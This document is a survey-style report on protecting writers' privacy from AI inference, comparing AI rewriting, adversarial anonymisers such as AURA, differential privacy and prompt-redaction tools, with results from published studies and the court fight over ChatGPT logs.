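Older attribution software fails more easily. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, studied people who have an AI assistant tidy up their writing without meaning to hide who they are. They trained software to recognise a fixed group of authors, then tested it on texts that a small model had rewritten for clarity and professionalism. For 50 bloggers, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15%. For 20 employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails are a standard test collection, it fell from 71% to 19%. For news articles by 25 journalists, it fell by only one percentage point, because each journalist covered a regular subject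 that the software could use to identify them.

Correcting grammar and spelling alone did much less to hide the author, but asking the assistant to preserve the writer's voice still removed most of the identifying signal. With eight original posts, the software identified all 20 bloggers, but its accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about half as the attacker collected more. That is still ten times the 5% expected by chance, so a person who rewrites everything can remain exposed if an attacker has a short list of suspects and several texts.

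Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, tried to tailor the rewriting to each author's habits. A small language model read five samples of someone's writing and described its sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote other texts to suppress those traits. On blog posts by ten authors, the attacker's F1 score fell from 66 to 26 out of 100, compared with 37 after an ordinary paraphrase. On reviews by nine Google users, it fell from 77 to 21, compared with 29 after an ordinary paraphrase.

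The description of the author's style may have contributed little. When Khan and colleagues asked only for a neutral style, the scores were 24 for the blogs and 23 for the reviews. Users can therefore ask for a neutral style without assembling samples of their own work.

The protection also shrinks if the attacker adapts. When Khan and colleagues retrained the attribution software on rewritten reviews, its score recovered from 21 to 35. A language model could adapt similarly if its training data included enough AI-polished text published under a person's name.

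Rewriting a text to disguise its style can also damage its meaning. In one example, an article on "human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". A reviewer might accept the loss of bluntness, but a novelist or a witness might not. Stronger protection means changing facts and opinions too, so the writer has to decide which ones the text can do without.

### Cover from everyone sounding alike

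If enough people use AI assistants, their writing might become so similar that style no longer identifies anyone. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found signs of this in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts, which all varied less in complexity from text to text after ChatGPT's release. The timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause, so they also had three older models rewrite texts from before the release. In most cases this reduced the variation, by between 21% and 50% where the change was statistically significant.

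Making writing more uniform only partly hides the writer's personal traits. The researchers trained software to infer traits such as age, gender and political affiliation from people's writing, then tested it on AI-rewritten versions. For gender, its F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Random guessing would score about 0.50, so rewriting removed roughly a third of the software's advantage over guessing. For age group, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing.

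After rewriting, the software's remaining guesses also leaned more towards older people, men and Democrats. That could mislead an attacker about a young Republican woman, but it would not protect an older man who votes Democrat.

Sourati and colleagues didn't try to name individual authors, and they found that rewriting left the meaning almost unchanged. Their results therefore give little reason to think that rewriting would protect someone whose arguments or expertise are recognisable. People who write without AI get no direct protection from others' use of it, and may stand out more as the writing around them becomes uniform.

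Having AI write the whole text appears to hide the author much better. In the study by Iyyer and colleagues, detection software classed 770 of the 1,559 published journal reviews as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of these, compared with 24% of the reviews classed as mixed and 45% of those classed as human. The groups may differ in other ways, since well-known researchers might be less inclined to have AI write their reviews. But an AI-written review contains fewer of the reviewer's own opinions, so there is less to recognise.

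Using a model to disguise a text's author can reveal that the author used AI. Malik and Awan warn that heavily rewritten messages may also escape AI detectors, but newer models are good at noticing them. Iyyer and colleagues found that, in their sample, the leading models recognised AI prose in about 80% of texts where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the words, and in over 95% of entirely AI-generated texts. A reviewer who disguised a review this way would be harder to name, but if the journal forbids AI, the editor, who knows who wrote each review, could see that the reviewer had broken the rules.

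## Rewriting text to defeat inference

Paraphrasing a text to disguise its style leaves most of its facts unchanged, and web-searching agents have used facts such as projects, employers and dates to identify interviewees. A rewriter can change the facts too, by turning "school bus driver" into "driver" or leaving the job out. It is hard to know which facts to change, so several research groups now use an attack to find them. One language model tries to infer things about the writer, and another changes the details that made those inferences possible.

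### An attacker that guides the rewriter

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built an adversarial anonymiser around the eight attributes from their earlier work on Reddit comments. It repeats two steps:

- An inference model reads the current text, guesses each attribute and explains which words led to the guess.
- A rewriting model receives the text and the explanations, and changes the words responsible.

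The loop stops when the inference model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a set number of rounds. Neither model sees earlier versions, so each attack uses only what an outsider would have. The rewriter may make a detail vaguer or drop it, but it may not invent one. In an example from Li and colleagues, who reuse the loop, "my husband and I" may become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I".

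Here is how two rounds might go on the redacted message from Ruth Calder, the invented school bus driver.

| Stage | Text | What the inference model could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | My husband lost his job when the piano factory closed, so I drive the school bus now. Our twins have just left for college. | Probably a married woman ("husband") in her forties or fifties ("twins", "college"), a school bus driver, in one of a few American towns that had a piano factory |
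| After round 1 | My partner lost their job when the factory closed, so I drive a bus now. Our kids have just left for college. | In a relationship, in their forties or fifties, a bus driver, probably in the United States ("kids", "college") |
| After round 2 | My partner lost their job when their workplace closed, so I have a new job now. Our children have just left home. | In a relationship, probably over 40 |

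A third round would probably target "partner" and "children". Each change is sensible, but together they remove most of what someone studying factory closures would want to know, such as which industry closed and what work the family found next. The central problem with rewriting is that the details that identify a person are often the ones the reader needs.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 of the real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the inference model, the rewriter and the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after redaction with Microsoft's Azure tool. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five.

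The attacker still got nearly half of its original answers right, but it did much worse on the details that help most in finding someone. When the correct answer was a city, GPT-4 got it right 24.6% of the time after Azure's redaction and 1.3% of the time after three rounds of rewriting. The difference was smaller for countries, with accuracy of 59.2% after redaction and 46.1% after rewriting. Some of the remaining correct answers were guesses based on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who discusses lipstick is a woman.

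Without the feedback, five rounds of anonymisation by GPT-4 protected people less than two rounds with it. The rewritten texts were also pleasant to read. Fifty people rated 200 anonymised texts and would have used 93% of the rewritten ones in place of the original, compared with 37% of those from Azure. Each round cost under 3.5 cents per comment. Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model, did almost as well as GPT-4, so an organisation can run the method on its own computers without showing the original text to an AI company.

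Using one model as both defender and attacker can make the defence look stronger than it is. Staab and colleagues, who used GPT-4 for both, checked this by also attacking the same texts with Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus. The three models' results were largely similar for four rounds, but in the fifth, GPT-4's attack made its own rewriting look about four percentage points safer than it was. None of the attackers searched the web, and they tried to infer eight attributes rather than a name.

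### False clues

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop but plants evidence for a false answer. If the writer is 30, the rewriter might add hints that they are 45. The loop stops as soon as the inference model guesses wrong, which usually takes one round.

On 525 synthetic conversations, the attacker's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 7.2%. It fell only to 43.2% with an older method, the adversarial anonymiser, when Frikha and colleagues ran it themselves. For the 7.2% result, the same small model, Phi-3-small, did both the rewriting and the attacking. When other models did the rewriting, the attacker's accuracy was between 13.5% and 15.4%, still far lower than with the adversarial anonymiser.

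An attacker who knows the rule could do better, as with Duong and colleagues' swapped pronouns. If the tool always plants a false value and sex is recorded as male or female, a text that points to a man must come from a woman. The tool could prevent this by picking at random from all the options, including the true one, but some texts would then point to the true value.

False clues work better for a forum user who wants to hide their age or income while discussing a problem than for a researcher, who needs true details.

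### Choosing a fact to keep

*Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) presents RUPTA, which adds a model that scores how well the text still supports a chosen use, such as working out the writer's occupation. Another model lists its best guesses at the personal information. A third edits the text until the right answer is no longer among those guesses, and only then tries to restore usefulness without undoing the protection.

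Yang and colleagues compared the methods on real Reddit comments. An attacker tried to infer attributes such as sex and location. They also used an ordinary classifier to predict the writer's occupation, which represented the information a researcher wanted.

| Treatment | Attacker's success | Occupation classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| Redaction with Azure | 45.9% | 57.0% |
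| IncogniText | 37.6% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial anonymiser | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| RUPTA | 35.8% | 35.8% |

RUPTA protected people about as well as the adversarial anonymiser and kept more of the occupational information, but its rewriting still eliminated over a third of the classifier's correct answers. It also had the advantage of being told which fact to keep, whereas a hospital or archive that releases text for many purposes can't specify what every future reader will need.

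IncogniText did far worse here than in its developers' own test, where the attacker was a small model. The two tests also used different comments, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap, but a single test in which a weak attacker rarely succeeds is poor evidence of safety.

The attacker could still name about 53% of the people in celebrity biographies after either RUPTA or the adversarial anonymiser had rewritten them. RUPTA kept slightly more of the occupational information (96% accuracy versus 92%).

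### AURA

These methods protect a fixed list of attributes from a model that can't search the web. An agent trying to identify an interviewee may not need any of the eight attributes if it can find the paper the interviewee described. Li and colleagues designed AURA (Anonymization with Utility-Retention Adaptation) to defend against this kind of attacker.

AURA first has an agent with web search try to identify the interviewee from the original transcript. For the invented scientist who spent a doctorate measuring how fast lichen spreads on slate roofs near a cement works, the agent might find the thesis. A model then turns the evidence into general categories, such as research area, tools used or career stage, and adds them to the usual eight attributes. The agent runs only once per interview, because repeating the search in every round would be slow and expensive.

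Next, AURA runs the adversarial anonymiser's loop with this longer list, for up to five rounds. AURA uses the result only to locate the risky phrases. It compares the rewritten transcript with the original and replaces each changed passage in the original with a numbered blank, as in "I spent my doctorate measuring [1] near [2]". The rest of the interview stays in the scientist's own words.

Another model fills in the blanks, producing four candidates. It receives the original phrases and a summary of what makes the interview useful for research, but it must not restore anything that someone could look up. In one candidate, the scientist might have measured "how an organism spreads" near "an industrial site", while another might mention only "environmental changes".

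AURA then scores each candidate in three ways:

- how much it still reveals about each attribute on the list
- how many of five details (occupation, expertise, use of AI, region and stage of life) are too specific
- how much research content it has lost

It rejects candidates with more than two overly specific details and picks the remaining one that reveals least. If candidates tie, it picks the one that loses the least content. If every candidate has more than two overly specific details, it picks the one with the fewest.

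### Results on 53 identifiable interviews

Li and colleagues tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews for which they had already found a matching person or small group. Three models with web search attacked the rewritten transcripts, and an attack counted as successful if any name it returned was correct. The last column shows how much of the measured utility remained.

| Treatment | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4 Mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Utility kept |
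|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymiser | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the usual eight attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with the longer list (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with the longer list (Qwen3.5-27B) | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
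| AURA with the longer list (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

With the same eight attributes and the same model, AURA was no safer than the adversarial anonymiser. The attackers named an average of 10.7 people after one and 11 after the other. Adding the categories that the agent had found reduced the average to 3.3. Most of the benefit therefore came from attacking the original text before rewriting it, which a publisher could do with any rewriting method.

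Asking a model once to anonymise a transcript worked badly, especially with detailed instructions. Those instructions required keeping the text as intact as possible, and the model left in many of the clues.

With only 53 interviews, the exact rates are uncertain. GPT-5.4 Mini, the strongest attacker, named 7 people from interviews anonymised with AURA (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 25.3%) and 12 from those anonymised with the adversarial anonymiser (12.3% to 36.2%). These intervals overlap a lot, so AURA's advantage against this attacker could be much smaller than it looks. The evidence for an advantage is stronger with Gemini 3 Flash, which named 10 people after the adversarial anonymiser (9.4% to 32%) and nobody after two of the AURA versions, although that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%.

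Chance also affects the attacks. Li and colleagues attacked 17 rewritten transcripts twice on the same day, and the outcome changed for none of them with GPT-5.1, one with GPT-5.4 Mini and two with Gemini 3 Flash. A determined attacker can repeat the search and use several models. For the last version in the table, the three attackers together named at least 7 people and possibly as many as 11.

Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 53 these attackers could name from the unedited transcripts. Some of the apparent protection may therefore be failures that would have happened without any editing. This affects every row, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute numbers than for the comparison between methods.

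### What the rewritten interviews kept

Which method looks best can depend on how utility is measured. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words that the original and the new version share, so tools that change very little score well. In Frikha and colleagues' test, one method scored 93 out of 100 while the attacker's accuracy fell only from 71% to 62%. Staab and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 rate readability and meaning, and Yang and colleagues tested a specific use.

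Li and colleagues instead asked which facts a researcher could still recover. They took 340 facts about who the interviewees were and 732 about how they used AI from the 53 interviews. They paired every fact about a person with every fact about that person's use of AI, giving 4,758 pairs. A pair counts only if both facts survive, because a researcher comparing how nurses and teachers use AI needs both the job and the behaviour.

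Suppose an interview contains 6 facts about the person and 14 about their use of AI, which makes 84 pairs with one fact of each kind. If 5 and 13 of these facts survive rewriting, 65 pairs remain, or 77%. Losing one fact about the person removes 14 of the original 84 pairs, while losing one about AI use removes 6.

The losses behind AURA's 76% are uneven. The Qwen3.5-35B version kept 97.5% of the facts about AI use but only 75% of those about the person. In the GPT-4.1 version, occupation accounted for the most losses. A study comparing professions would therefore lose much more than a study of common complaints about AI, which would lose little.

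AURA's utility advantage over the adversarial anonymiser is also modest. With the same list and model, it kept 6.4 percentage points more utility (confidence interval 0.1 to 12.7). With the longer list and GPT-4.1, the gain was 5.6 points and the interval included zero.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, judged which facts had survived, and it sometimes marked a fact as lost when the rewritten text still contained it. But the measure also misses some damage. Paid volunteers judged that 13% of AURA's rewritten passages introduced something false, despite instructions to the rewriter not to. One passage described a person near the end of their doctoral research as having recently finished a research project. Li and colleagues did not test whether researchers would reach the same conclusions from the rewritten interviews as from the originals.

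### A stronger attacker later

Once an archive has published a transcript, anyone can attack that same copy with each new model. After Presidio's masking, GPT-5.1 named 26 people and GPT-5.4 Mini named 40. In Wen and Li's tests, neither learned redaction nor false details stopped every attacker, and the best set-ups used newer models than any in the AURA test.

How much a better model would gain depends on why the current ones failed. If 300 people fit everything left in a transcript, no model can pick out the right one from the transcript alone. If only one person fits, but the attacker failed to find the right web page, a model that searches better may succeed. Both cases count as failed attacks, so the results can't show how many of the 53 people have transcripts that also fit others and how many are only hard to find.

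Most of AURA's replacements are true but vague statements. They still narrow the search, and a later publication could supply the missing detail. The first attack may also have missed people in the other 1,197 interviews whom a later attacker could find.

Li and colleagues accept that their results don't establish protection against future models. They advise publishers to test each release against several attackers and to tell participants about the remaining risk. Publishers could also estimate how many people fit the rewritten text, as Krčo and colleagues did with census statistics. That estimate would be a better guide to long-term risk than the number of failed searches, but censuses don't record details such as whether someone studies lichen.

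### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses a proof instead of a test to establish a limit on how much anyone can learn about the input from the output, whatever model or outside information they have.

The basic idea is older than language models. A survey asks whether people have ever stolen from an employer. Each person secretly flips a coin, tells the truth if it lands heads, and otherwise flips again to decide between "yes" and "no". Someone who has stolen says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't says it 25% of the time. A "yes" is only three times as likely from someone who has stolen, so nobody can be sure from the answer whether a particular person did. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate of theft because the effect of the coin is known.

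Differential privacy expresses this limit with a number called ε (epsilon). Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024), in *DP-MLM*, give the definition for text. For any two possible inputs x and x′, and any output y, a randomised method M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) = y] ÷ Pr[M(x′) = y] ≤ e^ε

In the survey, the largest ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy, and if ε is 0, the output reveals nothing about the input.

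An attacker can use the ratio to update the odds. Suppose the attacker thinks a message is equally likely to come from a school bus driver or a nurse. With ε = 1, seeing the output can shift the odds to at most 2.7 to 1. With ε = 10, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

DP-MLM rewrites a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It blanks out the token and gives a small language model both the original sentence and the partly rewritten one. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, and DP-MLM picks a replacement at random, favouring tokens with high scores. In an example from Meisenbacher and colleagues, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow".

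A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. A token with score u has a weight of e^(u/T), and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the tokens, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The method also caps the scores, so that changing the original sentence can alter any score by at most a fixed amount, Δ. Such a change can alter the chosen token's weight and the total weight by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T) each. The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), which gives ε = 2Δ/T.

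This limit applies to one token. Under the basic rule for combining such guarantees, the limits add up, so a text of n tokens has a total ε of nε. At ε = 10 per token, 100 tokens have a total ε of 1,000, and the permitted ratio is a number with 435 digits. An ε of about 23 is enough to pick one person out of eight billion, and three tokens exceed that. The proof is still valid, but it no longer rules out anything an attacker might want to do. The actual leak may be far smaller, though, because the total is only an upper limit.

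### DP-MLM against web search

Li and colleagues ran DP-MLM on the same 53 interviews at seven settings.

| ε per token | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4 Mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| 70 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| 120 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 59.1% |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

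At ε = 10, DP-MLM turned the text into gibberish, so the attackers identified nobody, but the judging model could recover none of the 1,072 facts. At ε = 50 and above, DP-MLM kept less utility than AURA and, in most cases, let the attackers identify more people.

ε predicted little about the outcome. At ε = 10 per token, the proof permits an almost unlimited leak, yet every attack failed. The evidence that this setting is safe therefore comes from the test, as it does for AURA. A real guarantee would need a far smaller total ε. A total of 1 over 100 tokens, for example, would allow only 0.01 per token, and the text was already useless at 10.

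Other ways of rewriting text under differential privacy have had the same problem. Ochs and Habernal describe a method that removes identifiers, then rewrites the rest. Its output lost much of its usefulness even at values of ε too high to offer meaningful protection.

Replacing words individually causes further problems, which Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) describe in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*. The output has the same number of words as the input, so the guarantee covers only texts of equal length. The order of clauses also stays the same, and sentence structure alone can help identify an author. Word replacement also damages grammar. With an older method at ε = 10, about one word in 13 changed its part of speech, for example from noun to adjective. That method defines ε differently from DP-MLM, so their figures aren't comparable.

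Mattern and colleagues also warn about methods that multiply ε by a measure of the distance between two texts. Longer texts tend to be further apart, so a smaller ε can describe the same leak. Anyone comparing two products needs to know whether each ε covers a word, a document or a person.

DP-MLM uses more context than the methods criticised above, but it still rewrites a sentence token by token. By default it leaves common words such as "the" and "of" unchanged, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover them. Mosteller and Wallace used such words to help tell Madison's writing from Hamilton's.

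People may not accept such text even when it protects them. Meisenbacher and colleagues surveyed 721 people (*The Sixth Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). Each saw messages at five levels of protection and chose the version they would share. They picked the unprotected text 59% of the time and the most protected version 2%, although on average they scored highly on a questionnaire about privacy concerns. They were especially reluctant to use the output of DP-MLM and another method that replaces individual words. Several said they chose whichever version made sense.

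### Private synthetic text

Rewriting a single text under differential privacy is so destructive because the result must be almost equally likely whatever the original text was. A note about a broken hip and a note about pneumonia would have to produce much the same output. Mattern and colleagues contrast this with the central model of differential privacy, in which a trusted organisation collects everyone's records and only has to ensure that no single record has much effect on the combined result.

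Private synthetic text uses the central model. A hospital trains a language model on all its notes with a method that limits the influence of each note, then uses it to write notes about patients who don't exist. If ε is 1 for each note, publishing the synthetic notes can change the odds that Helen Marrow's note was in the training data by a factor of at most 2.7, however long her note is and however many synthetic notes the hospital publishes. This is a much stronger guarantee than ε = 10 for every token.

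The promise depends on what counts as one record. If the limit applies to each note and Helen has 20 notes, her total is 20, which permits a ratio of about 485 million. The hospital would have to limit each patient's influence instead. Even then, a fact that appears in many patients' notes, such as a doctor's name or an accident at a local factory, could reappear in the synthetic notes.

Leaving out differential privacy gives better text but removes the privacy guarantee, so a model may repeat what it learned from a particular patient. In Xin and colleagues' tests, differentially private synthetic versions of the medical texts leaked far less than ordinary synthetic versions but didn't help in answering the exam questions. A larger collection should help because each record can then contribute less, but these results are a reason to test whether synthetic notes are useful before replacing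 real ones.

Synthetic notes may be good enough for testing a hospital's software or training a program to sort documents. A synthetic court judgment can't replace the original, because the public needs to know how the judge decided a real case. Researchers can't quote a synthetic interview participant as evidence of what anyone thinks.

The guarantee loses the most useful information in rare cases. If Helen is the only patient with Erdheim-Chester disease, it requires the model to learn almost nothing about the disease from her note, so a researcher studying the disease would still need her original note.

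## Redacting prompts before they reach a chatbot

Hospitals, courts and archives can take their time over a text before releasing it. Someone who wants help from a chatbot usually pastes in whatever they have, and the company that runs the model receives it immediately. A redaction layer is software on the user's computer that removes personal details from a prompt before sending it, then puts them back into the answer.

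### One prompt, there and back

Suppose Ruth Calder, the invented school bus driver, asks a chatbot to make an email to the passport office more polite.

| Stage | Text of the email |
|---|---|
| Ruth's draft | I'm Ruth Calder of 9 Mill Lane, Alder Falls. You've had my old passport, no. 561204873, for ten weeks. I drive a school bus and can only travel in July. |
| Sent to the chatbot | I'm [PERSON_1] of [ADDRESS_1]. You've had my old passport, no. [PASSPORT_1], for ten weeks. I drive a school bus and can only travel in July. |
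| Returned by the chatbot | My name is [PERSON_1] and I live at [ADDRESS_1]. I sent you my old passport, no. [PASSPORT_1], ten weeks ago. As a school bus driver I can travel only in July, so I would be grateful for any news. |
| Restored on Ruth's laptop | My name is Ruth Calder and I live at 9 Mill Lane, Alder Falls. I sent you my old passport, no. 561204873, ten weeks ago. As a school bus driver I can travel only in July, so I would be grateful for any news. |

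Presidio or a similar tool can detect the personal data. The layer numbers its placeholders so that two people in the same email stay distinct, and keeps a list of the real values on the laptop. When the answer arrives, the layer looks up each placeholder in the list and restores the real value. This fails if the model has altered a placeholder, for example by dropping its number.

Redaction did no harm here, because the chatbot could write politely without the passport number. But if Ruth asks which passport office near her has same-day appointments, the chatbot needs her address. A realistic false address would be worse than a placeholder, because the chatbot would confidently recommend an office in the wrong place.

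A filter can also remove details the user didn't consider private. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, a free redaction model released in April 2026, includes an example email about the "Q2 rollout" of a product launching on 18 September. The filter masks the launch date along with the names and contact details. A chatbot could still correct the redacted email's grammar, but it couldn't point out that the launch date may not match "Q2".

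### How much a filter catches

Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. It detects eight types of information: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a large synthetic test set, it found 98% of the identifying text, and 94% of the text it masked was identifying.

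The filter's model card (OpenAI, 2026) also reports harder tests. In one, the filter processed short English examples, some with only the private detail and others with a phrase identifying it, such as "this is my home landline number". The table shows the share of private details the filter found.

| Type | No phrase | Phrase before the detail | Phrase after the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 97% |
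| Name | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Account number | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Password or other secret | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Date | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Address | 21% | 41% | 37% |

The filter missed most addresses even when the phrase was present. A prompt pasted together from notes may have no such phrases, so the 98% from the main test is a poor guide to what the filter would catch there. The filter is also less likely to catch a detail the further it is from its explanation, as when a user says that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number and gives the number much later.

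The filter found 80% of the personal details in invented medical and legal questions similar to those people ask chatbots. Only 41% of what it masked counted as personal, partly because the test counted only details about the person asking. Further training on a tenth of the available examples raised both figures to 96%. An organisation that can label its own examples for training should therefore get much better protection than someone who uses the filter unchanged.

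None of the filter's eight types covers an illness, an occupation or a family event, and users can't add a type without retraining the filter. By design, it often keeps context that isn't strongly linked to a person. OpenAI says the filter is not an anonymisation tool and recommends human review for sensitive medical, legal and financial work.

### Letting a local model write the prompt

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model on the user's computer to read the whole request and write a new prompt for a stronger remote model, leaving out private details. The local model then uses the remote model's answer and the original request to write the final reply. For a job application, the remote model might receive only a request for a formal email about a post in an operations department, and the local model would add the employer and the applicant's details.

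The test used 237 real requests to ChatGPT that contained private details, mostly in job applications, business documents and quoted emails. A language model judged whether each reply was at least as good as the one the user had originally received. It also checked which private details appeared in the prompt sent to the remote model. The remote model in the table is GPT-4o-mini.

| Set-up | Replies at least as good | Private details sent |
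|---|---|---|
| Remote model, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Remote model, redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| PAPILLON with Mistral Small | 85.3% | 27.4% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.2 1B | 58.0% | 39.3% |

Redaction automatically gets a perfect privacy score, because the researchers defined a private detail as anything GPT-4o-mini removed when they asked it to redact the request. Language models tend to remove too much in this task, so a more careful filter might have lowered quality by less than 11 points.

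A bigger problem for redaction is that the small local model, given the full prompt, did better on its own than a stronger model given a redacted version, and it sent nothing to anyone. PAPILLON beat the local model by four percentage points, or about nine of the 237 replies. In a sample of 50 comparisons, people agreed with the judging model only about two thirds of the time, so this small lead is weak evidence that involving the remote model was worth the leak.

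PAPILLON's local model could also fail to pass on what the user wanted. It wrote one prompt requesting a paraphrase of a message about a customer's clothes, but left out the message. When a user wanted an email rewritten, it wrote a prompt about cheap transport instead. The 7.5% figure also covers only explicit details in single requests. Li, Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge that people reveal private facts, such as medical conditions, in ways that are harder to extract.

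A report on a privacy hackathon by OpenAI (2026) describes Ghost, a proposed program that would run on the user's device and warn what a reader could infer from a text before the user submits it. The warning could cover the school bus as well as the passport number. Users would still have to decide what to change, and vaguer wording may not prevent those inferences, as Xin and colleagues found with real ChatGPT conversations.

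### Where a prompt can end up

A redaction layer has to deal with several risks, and it reduces some much more than others.

The provider's logs are the most immediate risk. If Ruth's passport number never leaves her laptop, the logs can't contain it, even if the rest of what she wrote makes it obvious who she is. But the logs are tied to her account, which may include her email address or payment details. Chatbots also collect information about users' devices and locations, as Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* points out. Masking "Ruth Calder" in the text therefore doesn't stop the provider from linking her to a lost job or a question about an illness.

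Someone who steals both the logs and the account records learns the same things. Redaction still prevents serious harm in a breach by removing passwords and bank account numbers, which a thief could use directly. If the thief gets only the text, the missing names also make it harder to tell who wrote what, although an agent with web search might work it out in some cases.

Staff or contractors may read conversations too. Two ChatGPT users have accused OpenAI of letting workers at other companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has tested the claim yet. Masking names should help a good deal against a reviewer who sees only the text and has no reason to investigate, but a reviewer from Alder Falls who knows the school bus driver could still recognise them.

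Large chatbot developers train their models on consumers' conversations by default, though most let users opt out. If a passport number is redacted before the prompt is sent, a future model can't memorise it from that conversation. Removing Ruth's name should also make the model less likely to connect her with the rest of the conversation when somebody asks about her.

Redaction protects least against inference by the chatbot itself, which has to read the remaining text to answer. GPT-4 could still infer many Reddit users' locations after a commercial tool had redacted their text, and newer models can sometimes recognise a writer from a text with no identifiers.

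Finally, a court can order the provider to hand over its logs, as a US court has done with ChatGPT conversations.

### Twenty million conversations as evidence

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduces their articles. They eventually accepted a sample of 20 million conversations, which OpenAI de-identified with its own tool. In its objections to the court, OpenAI (2025) explains that the tool removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but is not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, personal finances or confidential source code.

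In October 2025, OpenAI proposed searching the sample and handing over only conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers' estimates imply that this would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. For the rest, OpenAI offered automatically generated labels showing what people had used ChatGPT for. The publishers wanted the whole sample, on a hard drive or in a private cloud, according to the commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*.

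Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider on 3 December. She held that conversations unrelated to news were also relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied the judges: the smaller sample, de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties can use the logs. Stein also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily.

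We can't tell from these safeguards how many users an agent could identify. OpenAI reminded the court that two *Times* reporters had traced one of the 650,000 people in the AOL search logs. OpenAI had an interest in resisting the order, but its concern is reasonable. Ko and colleagues' agent later identified someone from ChatGPT sessions with the names masked.

OpenAI's other objection was that details of someone's finances or immigration status can be private even if no reader knows whose they are. It noted that the court had refused to make the *Times* hand over its own chat logs. The newspaper had argued, in part, that those logs contained confidential journalistic work.

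Reducing the sample may protect users more than OpenAI suggested when it called the reduction "cold comfort" to the people whose chats were included. OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs. If the total were 20 billion and the selection were random, someone with 1,000 conversations would have about one in the sample. That conversation could still be deeply embarrassing, but an attacker would have far fewer details to combine than in the person's full history. The publishers chose the conversations from a list of metadata, so the selection may not have been random.

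Restricted access probably does more than redaction to keep these users anonymous. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that only the *Times*' lawyers and expert analysts may see the data, and quotes a lawyer who can't imagine them trying to identify anyone. That seems right, but the court also ordered a copy for the book authors who are suing OpenAI. Each copy adds a risk of theft or mishandling, and if the data leaked, redaction would be the main protection left.

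The redaction also hindered the case. Judge Wang called OpenAI's over-redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch, according to MLex. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises filings that describe billions of redactions, which hid the names of news outlets and reporters. Even two billion would average 100 per conversation. The tool removed names that publishers need to find copies of their articles, but its design left users' medical details in place.

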